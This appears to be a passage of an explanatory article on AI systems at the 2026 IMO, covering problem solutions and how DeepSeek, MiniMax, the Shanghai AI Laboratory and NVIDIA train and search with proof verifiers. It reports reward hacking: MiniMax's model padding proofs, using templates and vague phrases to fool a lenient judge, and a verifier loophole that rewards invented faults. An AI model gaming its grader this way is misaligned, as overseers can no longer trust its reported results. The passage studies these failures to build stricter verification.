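Mulan and Shan-Yu both know an angle θ between 0° and 180°. Shan-Yu makes a paper triangle, and Mulan wins if it has an angle of exactly θ. Otherwise, she cuts from one corner to a point on the opposite side, and Shan-Yu throws away one of the two pieces. They repeat this with the remaining triangle. Mulan can guarantee a win exactly when θ is 180°/n for some whole number n ≥ 2.

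Chen's solution starts from the fact that Mulan wins once the triangle has an angle that is a multiple of θ. If the angle is 3θ, for example, she splits it into θ and 2θ. Shan-Yu would lose at once if he kept the piece with θ, so he keeps the other, and Mulan then splits its 2θ angle into two angles of θ.

To get such a multiple, she first cuts along an altitude, which leaves a right-angled triangle whichever piece Shan-Yu keeps. If n = 2, she has already won with the right angle. If n ≥ 3, some multiple of θ is greater than 45° and at most 90°. The triangle's smallest angle is at most 45°, so she can cut from the right angle to the opposite side and make this multiple where the cut meets that side. The angle on the other side of the cut is 180° minus this multiple, which is also a multiple of θ because 180° is, so both pieces have an angle she can use. For example, if θ is 36° and the smallest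 angle is 30°, she can make angles of 72° and 108°, which are 2θ and 3θ.

If 180° is not a multiple of θ, Shan-Yu starts with a triangle in which no angle is a multiple of θ. Chen proves that cutting such a triangle can never put multiples of θ in both pieces, so Shan-Yu can always keep a piece that has none. Suppose θ is 50° and Shan-Yu starts with an equilateral triangle. If Mulan cuts one of its 60° angles into 50° and 10°, Shan-Yu keeps the piece with angles of 10°, 60° and 110°.

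A few experiments with right angles and halved angles suggest the answer, and both strategies are short.

### Problem 5: a function between two means

Contestants must find every function f that turns positive numbers into positive numbers and satisfies, for all positive x and y,

√((x² + f(y)²)/2) ≥ (f(x) + y)/2 ≥ √(x f(y))

The outer expressions are the quadratic mean and the geometric mean of x and f(y). The ordinary average of x and f(y) always lies between them, but the middle expression is the ordinary average of f(x) and y instead. If f adds a constant c to every number, both ordinary averages equal (x + y + c)/2, so the inequalities hold.

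The solutions are therefore f(x) = x + c with c ≥ 0. Chen's notes give the answer as c > 0, which leaves out f(x) = x, although the proof allows for that function. A marker could reasonably take a point from a contestant for the same slip.

The proof that there are no others starts by replacing x with f(y). Both outer expressions become f(y), so the middle one must too, which gives f(f(y)) + y = 2f(y). This means that y, f(y) and f(f(y)) are evenly spaced. Applying f repeatedly to any starting number therefore produces an endless evenly spaced sequence, and its spacing can't be negative because every term is positive.

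The remaining step is to show that every starting number gives the same spacing. Suppose two starting numbers gave different positive spacings, A and B, with A smaller. The right-hand inequality then implies that the square roots of the later terms in one sequence stay at least √(B − A) away from those in the other. But the square roots of evenly spaced numbers get closer together as the numbers grow. For example, √10,001 is only about 0.005 more than √10,000. The two sets of square roots must therefore eventually come closer than √(B − A), which is a contradiction.

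The function might still leave some numbers unchanged and add a fixed amount D to all the others. Chen calls this an annoying edge case, and a solution that ignores it can look finished. The original inequalities imply that an unchanged number and a shifted one must be more than D apart. Every number within D of a shifted number is therefore also shifted, and repeating this step shows that every positive number is shifted.

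The opening substitution is a standard trick, which helps explain why the strongest teams did so well on this problem. The comparison of square roots is less routine. Chen also outlines a proof that avoids it by using calculus to show that f has slope 1 everywhere.

### Problem 6: a sequence that repeats

An infinite sequence starts with a whole number a₁ greater than 1. Each new term is the smallest whole number that is larger than the previous term and shares a factor greater than 1 with every earlier term. Contestants must prove that for some positive whole numbers T and L, every term is L less than the term T places after it.

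Chen uses the example a₁ = 15, which gives

15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45, 48, 50, 54, …

The term after 15 is 18, which shares the factor 3 with 15, while 16 and 17 share no factor with it. Although 21 shares a factor with 15 and 18, it is not in the sequence because it shares none with 20. From 45 onwards, the first eight terms repeat with 30 added, so T is 8 and L is 30. The sequence consists of all numbers from 15 upwards that are divisible by at least two of the primes 2, 3 and 5.

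The problem is hard because every new term adds a condition that all later terms must meet, and new terms can bring in new primes, such as the factor 7 in 42. A proof has to show that only finitely many of these conditions matter.

**Redundant terms.** A number x that is at least a₁ belongs to the sequence exactly when it shares a factor with every term smaller than x. Some of these checks are unnecessary. For example, the prime factors of 18 are 2 and 3, which both divide 42, so any number that shares a factor with 18 also shares one with 42. A term is redundant if its prime factors include all those of an earlier term. With a₁ = 15, every term except 15, 18 and 20 is redundant.

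The main step is to prove that every term divisible by a prime larger than a₁² is redundant. Suppose aₙ = pc is such a term, where p is the large prime. By the rule of the sequence, aₙ shares a prime factor q with a₁. Since q ≤ a₁ < p, q must divide c.

In the sequence c, qc, q²c and so on, each number is q times the one before. Since q ≤ a₁ and aₙ > a₁², multiplying a number below a₁ by q can't give aₙ or more. So some number b in the sequence satisfies a₁ ≤ b < aₙ.

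Chen then uses induction to show that b belongs to the sequence. If the claim holds for all terms before aₙ, then those that aren't redundant have no large prime factors, so the factor that each shares with aₙ must come from c. Since b is a multiple of c, it shares that factor too. So b is an earlier term, and all its prime factors divide aₙ, which makes aₙ redundant.

The term 42 is a small example of the idea, with p = 7, c = 6 and q = 3, although 7 is not larger than 15². Among the numbers 6, 18 and 54, 18 lies between 15 and 42 and makes 42 redundant.

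Only primes up to a₁² can now affect whether a number belongs to the sequence. Let L be the product of these primes. Adding L to a number doesn't change which of them divide it, so for every x ≥ a₁, x belongs to the sequence exactly when x + L does. T is the number of terms in any stretch of length L. For a₁ = 15, L is vastly larger than 30, but the problem requires only that some L works. Chen remarks that with more care the primes up to a₁ would be enough.

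The argument depends on the size of the numbers. Chen reports that some coordinators tried to prove a version that used only sets of primes and ignored the order of the whole numbers, but that version turned out to be false. A solution to Problem 6 that never uses size must therefore contain an error.

Contestants seem to have got little credit for anything short of the main step. All 18 members of the Chinese, British and Swiss teams scored 0, 1 or 7 on this problem, and eight of them scored 1, according to figures from the IMO and the British Mathematical Olympiad. Moshkov and colleagues report that NVIDIA's system also scored 1.

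### Comments on RedNote's proofs

Most of the published comments on the style of RedNote's proofs come from two gold medallists in the CMO, China's national contest. Liu Hanzuo, who has won two CMO golds, called dots-note-3.0's solution correct and beautiful, with a compact structure and natural logic, and ranked it among the more concise and elegant IMO solutions. Wang Qiantong also found it elegant. He thought the usual solution was already clever but said that dots-note-3.0 went straight to the hardest and most essential part of the problem.

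QbitAI published both comments on 22 July in an article on 网易 that celebrated RedNote's result. 机器之心 returned to Wang's view in August, and also reported praise from a Hugging Face employee and from developers of SGLang, a program for running language models. Both articles were favourable, as were the opinions they reported. In a fairer test of style, mathematicians would compare the proof with students' solutions without knowing who or what wrote each one.

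QbitAI also reports Wang as saying that human contestants would find it hard to think of this approach. That seems too strong if the approach is the induction on Liu's segments. Chen's notes, dated 17 July, five days before RedNote's result became public, contain a similar induction, so someone outside RedNote had probably found it independently.

Chen agrees that the induction is shorter, though "tricky", and considers the full graph argument overkill for segments whose lengths are powers of 2. But the graph argument also proves that for any division Liu might choose, the gap is at least the smallest difference between two groups of his segments. Since Xiang can also keep the gap from exceeding that difference, this determines the result for every division. The problem requires the result only for Liu's best division, which is all the induction covers.

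## How Chinese laboratories train models to write and check proofs

Neither Huawei nor RedNote has published how it trained its contest system. Three other Chinese laboratories have described their methods in detail: DeepSeek in November 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory in May 2026 and MiniMax in June 2026. These methods resemble the system RedNote has described, which writes, checks and repairs proofs, but no public evidence shows that Huawei or RedNote used any of them.

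### Why a correct answer is not enough

Models are usually trained in mathematics by rewarding them when their final answer matches the known one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this fails for proofs. First, wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so rewarding the answer would encourage the student to cross out digits again. Second, many problems have no final answer to compare. Problems 1, 2 and 6 of the 2026 olympiad asked only for a proof.

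Shao and colleagues also found that models trained on answers are bad at checking proofs and often accept ones with obvious flaws. Such a model can't usefully check its own work, so DeepSeek started by training a verifier.

### DeepSeek's verifier and meta-verifier

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website about contest mathematics, and had one of its existing models write proofs for them. Mathematicians then marked a sample of the proofs on the same scale as NVIDIA's verifier, with 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and predict the experts' mark, without seeing a reference solution. Its reward was

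1 − |predicted mark − expert mark|

A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts marked 0 therefore earns 0.5.

This reward has a loophole because it depends only on the mark, not on the faults the verifier lists. Suppose a proof that n² + n is always even covers only even values of n, so the experts give it 0. A verifier could also give it 0 but wrongly report an error in the factorisation of n² + n, and it would still receive the full reward. A model that later used this criticism to repair the proof would rewrite a correct line and still leave out the odd values of n.

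To fix this, DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier, a second model that reads the verifier's criticism and judges whether the faults are real and justify the mark. Experts graded criticisms to train it. DeepSeek multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so the verifier could get no reward for a correct mark if it had invented a fault. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks remained as accurate as before.

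Shao and colleagues measured that improvement with the meta-verifier itself and give no matching figure from human experts. Since the verifier was trained to earn high scores from the meta-verifier, part of the gain could come from learning what that model scores highly.

### A reward for accurate self-assessment

With a verifier in place, DeepSeek could train a generator, the model that writes the proofs. It first noticed that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore made self-assessment part of the training. The generator writes a proof, lists its faults and gives it a mark. If the response has the required format, its reward is

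R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's mark for the proof, s′ is the generator's own mark, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. The table shows five cases, assuming m is 1 when the two marks agree and 0 when they don't.

| Verifier's mark (s) | Generator's own mark (s′) | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
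| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The generator receives a reward of 0.24 if it reports a fatal flaw in its proof, and nothing if it denies the flaw. Writing fatally flawed proofs and reporting the flaws is still a poor strategy, because a proof with a minor error receives 0.38 even when the generator overrates it.

A generator trained with this reward should call its proof correct even if the proof is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose the proof is correct with probability p and otherwise fatally flawed. If the generator gives itself a score of 1, its average reward is p, and if it gives itself 0, its average reward is 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p). The first is larger whenever p is above 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would be a low standard for a contest submission, and DeepSeek applies a much stricter test when it searches for a final proof.

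### Training without human markers

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler and mathematicians take longer to find them, so DeepSeek gradually automated their work. For each new proof, the verifier writes many separate criticisms, and the meta-verifier checks several times whether the reported faults are real. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the criticisms that give the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If no criticism reports a real fault, the proof gets 1. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

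This works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, automatic marks replaced human marking entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that these marks agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every criticism misses the same flaw, the proof gets a 1, and training on that mark teaches the verifier to miss the flaw again.

### DeepSeek's search and results

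For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 generates 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 reviews. In each round of revision, it takes the 64 best proofs and pairs each with eight reviews, with priority given to those that report faults. It writes one revised proof for each pair, or 512 in all. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 reviews, or after 16 rounds. As in Huang and Yang's loop, a flawed proof would pass if the verifier missed the flaw every time.

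The system solved Problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 IMO, which are worth 35 points in total. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in North America, it solved 11 of the 12 problems completely and the other with minor errors. It scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. Mathematicians working with DeepSeek marked the proofs, so neither score is official. DeepSeek released the model after both contests, so its training data could have included published solutions.

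### How a model exploits a lenient verifier

Verifying proofs is harder when the verifier provides the training reward than when it only marks finished work, because the model learns to produce whatever the verifier will accept. MiniMax found this with its M2 series of models. It used a single language model with a marking scheme as the judge, and scores rose for several hundred training steps, but much of the improvement was not real.

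*MaxProof* describes four habits the model acquired. Its proofs grew from about 3,500 characters to about 10,000, which made gaps harder to spot. More than 80% came to follow one template, with numbered steps, a "verification" section and a final answer. Phrases such as "it can be shown" replaced the hard part of the argument. The model also picked up wording that this particular judge rewarded.

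One training problem asked whether copies of a tile could cover two floors evenly, but the picture of the tile was missing. The model considered several shapes and chose a 2 × 2 square, partly on the assumption that a contest problem would have different answers for the two floors, as it does with a square. Its tidy proof about the square received full marks.

MiniMax had another judge, apparently also a language model, review 30 proofs with perfect scores from late in the run. This judge rated 17% of them correct, 50% partly correct and 33% incorrect.

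These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the second judge also made mistakes. One of the proofs was for Problem 5 of the 2010 IMO, which starts with one coin in each of six boxes. A player may remove a coin from one box and add two to the next, or make a second kind of move, which swaps the contents of two boxes. The question is whether a particular enormous number of coins can end up in the last box with the others empty. The model correctly answered yes, but the judge said the answer was no. In its supposed proof, the judge gave the coins in the six boxes weights of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and claimed that no move changes the total weight except by a multiple of 2011. But moving a coin out of the first box removes a weight of 1 and adds two weights of 2, so the total rises by 3.

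Another proof concerned whole numbers that can't be written as (x² − 1)/(y² − 1) with x and y greater than 1. The model wrote that these include every odd square from 9 upwards, which is false. The judge gave 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1) as a counterexample, but the right-hand side is 24/3, or 8, and 9 can't be written this way. A correct counterexample is 225 = (26² − 1)/(2² − 1).

Both proofs had serious gaps and deserved low marks, so the judge was right to reject them, but it gave invented reasons. DeepSeek's meta-verifier is meant to catch this fault, and MiniMax repeats both errors in its own discussion. The case for exploitation is still strong because the growth in length and the spread of the template don't depend on the second judge, but the share of proofs that were correct is much less certain.

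### MiniMax's stricter verifier

For its next model, M3, MiniMax built a verifier with four layers:

1. Fixed rules give zero to proofs that are empty, repetitive or too long.
2. A language model removes stock openings, step headings and "verification" sections, so that the judges see mostly mathematics.
3. Three judges mark the proof from 0 to 7. Two use a marking scheme based on a reference solution, and the third looks for errors without one.
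4. The lowest of the three marks becomes the reward.

Taking the lowest of three judges' marks reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. If each judge independently had a 30% chance of passing a given flawed proof, all three would pass it 2.7% of the time. But if each also had a 10% chance of rejecting a given correct proof, at least one would reject it about 27% of the time.

MiniMax accepts this trade because of how training uses the marks. The model writes several proofs of the same problem, and the training procedure gives each an adjusted score:

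(mark − average mark) / standard deviation of the marks

Training makes the model more likely to write proofs similar to those with positive adjusted scores, and less likely to write proofs similar to those with negative ones. Suppose four proofs get 7, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.9, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives adjusted scores of about 1.7, −0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. If the proof that got 7 is flawed and was accepted by mistake, training strongly reinforces it.

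MiniMax argues that a false reject usually loses no more than one good proof. This example suggests that it can do more harm. If the verifier wrongly gives the correct first proof 0, the marks become 0, 1, 0 and 0. The standard deviation falls to about 0.4, and dividing by such a small number gives the weak proof, with 1 point, an adjusted score of about 1.7, as much as the perfect proof got before. MiniMax limits this effect by skipping groups whose marks are nearly equal, but it doesn't give the threshold.

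### Training three skills

MiniMax trained separate versions of its model to write, check and repair proofs, then merged them into M3, the model it released. The version that writes proofs learned from the four-layer verifier.

That verifier needs several outside models and takes seconds or tens of seconds per proof, which is too slow for a search that has to check many candidates. MiniMax therefore trained the second version to imitate it. This version lists a proof's errors and gives one of four verdicts, from "no errors" to "fundamentally wrong". Its reward is based 70% on matching the original verifier's list of errors and 30% on matching the verdict. Like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, this weighting makes it hard to earn a high reward by giving the right verdict but listing the wrong errors.

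MiniMax trained the third version to repair proofs. Given a flawed proof and a criticism of it, the model wrote several corrections. MiniMax kept only those in which the verifier found no errors, then trained the model on them.

Training the first version had already produced many flawed proofs with criticisms, so the material for teaching checking and repair took almost no extra work to collect. All three versions therefore learned the same standard of correctness. MiniMax sees this as an advantage, but all three would also miss any kind of error that the original verifier misses.

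The strict verifier also affected the style of the proofs. Experts who reviewed M3's solutions to three of the easier 2025 problems found them correct but long, with exhaustive lists of cases instead of the main idea. These solutions seem very different from the short induction that RedNote's system wrote for Problem 3 in 2026.

### Searching a population of proofs

MaxProof is also the name of the search procedure that MiniMax runs with the merged model. It begins with 32 proofs of a problem and checks each one four times, keeping the lowest mark. It then runs up to ten rounds of revision. In each round, it selects four promising proofs that start differently, to avoid working on near copies.

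Each selected proof leads to two new ones. A "patch" corrects the listed errors and keeps the rest. A "rewrite" takes a different approach, on the assumption that the errors mean the original one is stuck. Both also use short summaries of the other proofs, which can supply ideas or reveal dead ends. After ten rounds, the search has produced up to 112 proofs.

It stops early only if two proofs receive full marks, because a single one might be a wrong proof accepted by mistake. The best four proofs then enter a knockout tournament, in which the model compares two at a time and votes three times on which is more correct.

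With this search, M3 scored 35 on the 2025 IMO and 36 on the 2026 USAMO, compared with 27 and 26 without it. M3 would have scored 40 on the USAMO if the tournament had always selected the best available proof. On Problem 2, a rewrite in the eighth round was worth 6 points, but the tournament selected a proof worth 2 because of its style.

The paper does not make clear whether the verifier saw reference solutions during the search. Its description of the search says the verifier receives only the problem and the proof, but its published template for the verifier's instructions also has a place for a reference solution. If the search used reference solutions, which contestants do not have during an exam, its scores would overstate how well it could do on a new exam.

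### Which components matter

The most useful stage-by-stage results come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's SU-01, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports its scores after each training stage on problems with easily checked answers and on two sets of proof problems, one basic and one advanced. The table gives the scores as percentages.

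| After this stage | Answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| Imitating another model's solutions, criticisms and repairs | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on whole proofs | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |
| Verification and refinement at test time | Not reported | 91.0 | 49.5 |

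Imitation made the model better at proofs but worse at finding answers. Rewarding correct answers then restored its ability to find them, and raised its score by 19 percentage points on basic proofs and 10 on advanced ones. DeepSeek's objection to such rewards therefore needs qualifying, because although they don't teach a model what a proof is, they can help one that has already learned to write proofs.

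The training stage that rewarded whole proofs made almost no difference on the basic problems but added 13 points on the advanced ones. The Shanghai laboratory graded the proofs with DeepSeekMath-V2, which it could use because DeepSeek had released it. The stage also introduced two other changes. In about a fifth of the training tasks, the model had to repair its own failed proofs. And when only one of eight attempts at a problem had worked, the training replayed that success until the model could solve the problem more often. Li and colleagues did not test the three changes separately, so the 13 points can't be credited to the proof reward alone.

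They ran a cleaner comparison of different example orders in the imitation stage. A model trained first on the examples least like its own writing scored 55.8% on the answer problems. Training in random order gave a score of 39.5%, and starting with the most familiar examples gave 24.3%. The final SU-01 was trained on different examples, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

The last stage used Huang and Yang's loop, with up to ten runs per problem and up to 30 cycles per run. It raised SU-01's score from 21 to 35 on the 2025 IMO and from 15 to 35 on the 2026 USAMO. These gains are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain because an automatic grader gave the lower scores and human experts gave the higher ones. The loop also required a lot of computation, with the median first draft on the USAMO problems using 106,000 tokens and the median revision 83,000.

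MiniMax's scores for each round help separate the effect of writing many proofs from that of repairing them, and the results differ between the two contests. On the USAMO, the best of the 32 first drafts for each problem already add up to 36 points, the same as the final score. The ten-point gain there seems to come from writing many proofs and choosing well among them, not from repair, although a note in the paper contradicts its table on Problem 6 and says that repairs were needed. The scores in the table are hard to reconcile with MiniMax's statement that 32 drafts alone would gain far less than ten points.

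On the 2025 IMO, by contrast, the best first drafts added up to only 24 points, and repairs brought the total to 35. On Problem 1, the best draft was worth 1 point until the model filled in an induction step it had skipped. The 24 is oddly low, since a single attempt at each problem supposedly scored 27. Different runs or grading could explain the discrepancy, so it is uncertain exactly how many points the repairs added.

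DeepSeek's two most distinctive ideas have had less testing. Shao and colleagues show that the meta-verifier improves the verifier's criticisms, but not how much this improves the final proofs. They also don't compare their generator with one trained only on the verifier's marks, so it is unknown how much the 24% for self-assessment helps.

None of these methods solved Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO. In MiniMax's search, all of the first 32 drafts scored 0, and the best mark was still 0 after ten rounds. SU-01's attempt depended on rearranging the columns of the grid in a way the problem doesn't allow.

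## NVIDIA's documented system and its 30 points

NVIDIA's system for the 2026 olympiad generated, verified and refined proofs in a loop, and the coordinators gave its solutions 30 points. It worked entirely in prose, without Lean, Python or any other tool. NVIDIA then published most of what an outsider would need to study the run: the model weights, training data, code, prompts, submitted proofs and a record of the computation spent on each problem.

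### Three versions of one model

NVIDIA's system used only three checkpoints of one language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. One was the general version, unchanged, and the other two were specialists that NVIDIA had trained from it. Each has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion for each token, according to *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math RL*, the description that accompanies one of the checkpoints. NVIDIA (2026) released the general version on 4 June, almost six weeks before the exams, so its training can't have included the 2026 problems.

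To train the imitation checkpoint, Moshkov and colleagues took 15,879 hard proof problems from the Art of Problem Solving website and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, write proofs and repair the failed ones up to three times. They also collected judgments of these proofs, and judgments of those judgments. Filtering left 414,890 training examples, of which 14% were new proofs and 16% were repairs. The other 70% were judgments, which trained the model to evaluate proofs.

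NVIDIA trained the reinforcement checkpoint by trial and error on the 9,597 problems that the general model solved only some of the time. The reward followed DeepSeekMath-V2's but left out the self-assessment part. Like the imitation checkpoint, this one started from the general checkpoint, so the two specialists developed separately, which mattered for the search.

### From 384 attempts to one submission

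The search begins with 384 attempts at each problem, 16 for each combination of the three checkpoints and eight prompts. One prompt asks only for a rigorous proof. The others ask the model to prove small lemmas first, compare at least three routes, look for counterexamples to its own argument, state every condition exactly, test each central claim for gaps, look for a quantity that never changes, or explore two routes and audit the better one. Looking for an unchanging quantity would suit Problem 1, whose solution depends on a greatest common divisor that no move alters. Moshkov and colleagues don't report which prompt led to the proof they submitted.

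The imitation and reinforcement checkpoints then each judge every proof eight times, without a reference solution. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it the full mark. If each judgment independently had a 95% chance of passing a correct proof, the proof would pass all 16 only 44% of the time. NVIDIA tolerates rejecting correct proofs because they stay in the pool, where the system can revise them or submit them later. A wrongly accepted proof does more damage because it ends the search on that problem.

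If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-ranked ones and sends each to all three checkpoints, along with up to eight criticisms. Each checkpoint writes four revisions of each proof, which makes up to 192 new proofs. The system adds these to the pool and puts them through the same 16 judgments. The proof submitted for Problem 2 came from this step, in the second round. The search can last eight rounds in total, so the system could write up to 384 + 7 × 192 = 1,728 proofs of a single problem.

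A checkpoint stops once it has written an accepted proof, while the others continue to the end of the round. The search can therefore end with three finalists, one from each checkpoint. If no proof has passed by the end, the highest-ranked one in the pool becomes the only finalist.

Each of the three checkpoints marks every finalist proof 16 times on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7. The system submits the proof with the highest average over these 48 marks, choosing the shorter one in a tie. Under the marking prompt, the model must work out from the problem alone what a complete solution has to establish. It must reserve at least 4 of the 7 points for the main idea and the critical steps, so that a proof missing these can't earn a high mark for careful routine work.

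### The official result and its cost

Four of the six solutions earned full marks, and those to Problems 3 and 6 earned one point each. In the table, "to proof" is all the computation used on a problem until the system had the proof it later submitted.

| Problem | Points | Round of submitted proof | Tokens to proof (millions) | Total tokens (millions) | GPU-hours to proof | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
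| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.57 | 218 | 11.7 | 459.2 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 | 318 | 479.3 | 670.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 | 641 | 240.9 | 1,387.7 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20.4 | 231 | 42.9 | 487.4 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36.4 | 253 | 76.7 | 533.9 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 | 650 | 612.9 | 1,246.2 |
| All | 30 | | 707 | 2,310 | 1,464.4 | 4,784.6 |

The system worked on all three of each day's problems at once. Its four complete proofs passed the final selection within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions. The other two submissions were ready within 100 minutes, and the rest of the 4.5 hours brought no improvement.

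The system used 31% of its tokens to find the six proofs it submitted. It used some of the rest to complete rounds that had already produced an accepted proof. On Problem 1, for example, it found the proof after 5.57 million tokens but used 218 million before it stopped. A larger share, about 870 million tokens, went to further attempts at Problems 3 and 6 that added no points.

NVIDIA's run on its GB200 chips took about 4,800 GPU-hours, equivalent to roughly 530 GPUs running throughout both sessions. The smallest single machine that NVIDIA recommends for one checkpoint has eight B200 GPUs with about 1.5 terabytes of memory in total. At the same speed per chip, that machine would need 25 days to repeat the run. The weights and code are free, but few university groups could afford to repeat the full run to check the score, let alone do so several times to see how much the score varies.

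### Problems 3 and 6

On Problems 3 and 6, the search reached its time limit without accepting a proof, so the system submitted its highest-ranked attempt for each. Its own verifier gave the two a combined score of only about 4 out of 14, so the system had failed to find a solution rather than accepted a wrong one as correct. A more lenient verifier would have helped only if the pool contained a correct proof ranked below the submitted one, which is possible but unlikely.

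Moshkov and colleagues released both submissions but didn't analyse the mistakes in them, so the marks are the main evidence in their account of what was missing. On Problem 3, the game with the stick, some students earned 3 or 4 points for incomplete solutions. NVIDIA's system earned one point, which suggests that it proved neither Liu's guarantee nor Xiang's strategy, although it may have found the right answer or the right division.

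The best attempt at Problem 3 came from the first round, and another 535 million tokens of search didn't improve on it. One possible reason is that the system had settled on a strategy that doesn't work, such as the one Chen refutes, in which Xiang keeps cutting one of the two longest pieces. Criticism can expose the flaw in such a strategy, but revising the details can't fix it. The system would have to abandon the strategy and think of matching whole groups of segments, but its refinement instructions are to write a better solution that fixes the reported faults or reuses promising ideas.

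NVIDIA's submission scored one point on Problem 6, which is about a repeating sequence. This was also a common score among students. The submission presumably lacked the main step, the proof that only a limited set of primes matters.

NVIDIA let the search continue after the deadline. In the eighth round, after 8 hours and 25 minutes, the system wrote a better proof of Problem 6. By then it had used 1.26 billion tokens on the problem, nearly twice as many as at the deadline. The new proof didn't pass the 16 judgments either, but a panel of independent mathematicians gave it 4 points out of 7, which would raise the total to 33.

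That 4 is unofficial, and the panel did not have the marking scheme. The Chinese, British and Swiss students scored only 0, 1 or 7 on the problem, so the official scheme may have given little credit for an incomplete argument, and the coordinators could well have given the late proof a different mark. Even so, the attempt suggests that revision can still make progress after hours without any, although the extra time changed nothing on Problem 3.

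### What improved the search

Full runs were too expensive to repeat, so Moshkov and colleagues tested their design on 30 other problems, worth 210 points in all. Twenty were new, written in collaboration with the olympiad author Titu Andreescu, and ten came from recent contests. Three models from other companies marked the proofs. Their marks are more useful for comparing versions of the system than for predicting an olympiad score.

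One test compared ways to use the first round. The table gives the number of problems with an accepted proof and the points for the top-ranked proof of every problem. The rule for accepting a proof was looser than the contest system's.

| Attempts per problem | Tokens (billions) | Problems with an accepted proof | Points out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 reinforcement | 0.76 | 13 | 135 |
| 256 reinforcement | 1.59 | 14 | 139 |
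| 128 reinforcement, 64 imitation | 1.55 | 15 | 159 |
| 128 reinforcement, 128 imitation | 2.36 | 18 | 159 |
| 128 reinforcement, 128 general | 1.06 | 13 | 140 |

Doubling the reinforcement checkpoint's attempts added 4 points. Spending about the same number of tokens on 64 attempts by the imitation checkpoint added 24.

More attempts help mainly with problems in a narrow middle range of difficulty. If a checkpoint has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, going from 128 attempts to 256 raises its overall chance from 72% to 92%. If its chance per attempt is 0.01%, the same doubling raises its overall chance only from 1.3% to 2.5%. A different checkpoint may have a reasonable chance on a problem that is almost hopeless for the first. With 128 attempts each, the two specialists produced accepted solutions to 18 problems. Five of these were solved only by the imitation checkpoint,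 and doubling the reinforcement checkpoint's attempts recovered just one of the five.

The general checkpoint's attempts led to no accepted proof on any problem that the specialists had missed, but NVIDIA kept it in the system as a source of variety for later rounds.

Revision also helped a great deal. With the complete system, the accepted proofs on the 30 problems were worth 91 points after the first round, 160 after the second and 167 after the third, with no change in the remaining five. The final total was 188, counting the best available proof on each problem where none had passed. The reinforcement checkpoint alone reached 180 with its own loop, so the advantage of three checkpoints over the best single one shrank to 8 points by the end. The two runs used different amounts of computation, so even that figure is uncertain.

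More elaborate procedures didn't raise the final results. Moshkov and colleagues tried several, using the general checkpoint and problems that it had not solved in the first round:

- **Sharing lessons.** The model extracted useful ideas and known errors from all the attempts at a problem and used them in each revision. This was ahead for the first few rounds, but after ten rounds of revision it had solved 42 of 51 problems by the verifier's standard, against 44 for the simple method.
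- **Ranking by worst marks.** The system preferred proofs with fewer zeros over proofs with a higher average. It too was faster at first, and ended level at 44.
- **Merging proofs.** The model combined the useful parts of four dissimilar proofs into a new one. After one round, merging and ordinary revision had each solved 22 of 47 problems, and 21 of these were the same.

Moshkov and colleagues also tested a shortcut to save computation, in which each first-round proof received three quick judgments instead of up to 64, and only the best 32 were revised. They checked it against problems that the standard method had eventually solved by revision. In 44% of them, the shortcut would have discarded the early draft that later became the accepted proof. Human experts read 14 of those accepted proofs and found 13 fully correct.

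The merging result is relevant to RedNote's system, which also combines material from several drafts. It suggests that merging alone isn't a large advantage, but the test covered one round with one model, and a model trained to merge proofs might do better.

### Why the loop alone does not explain 42

NVIDIA's system and RedNote's dots-note-3.0 both wrote many proofs for the same six problems, criticised them and revised them. NVIDIA's system scored 30 and dots-note-3.0 scored 42, so this basic procedure alone cannot account for a perfect score. Huawei has disclosed too little about Celia to make the same comparison.

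Model size probably doesn't explain the gap. If RedNote's contest model had the same design as the version the company later released, it had about half as many parameters as Nemotron 3 Ultra and used less than a third as many per token. More computation of the same kind doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because NVIDIA's score stopped rising after 100 minutes and the extra hours added at most three unofficial points.

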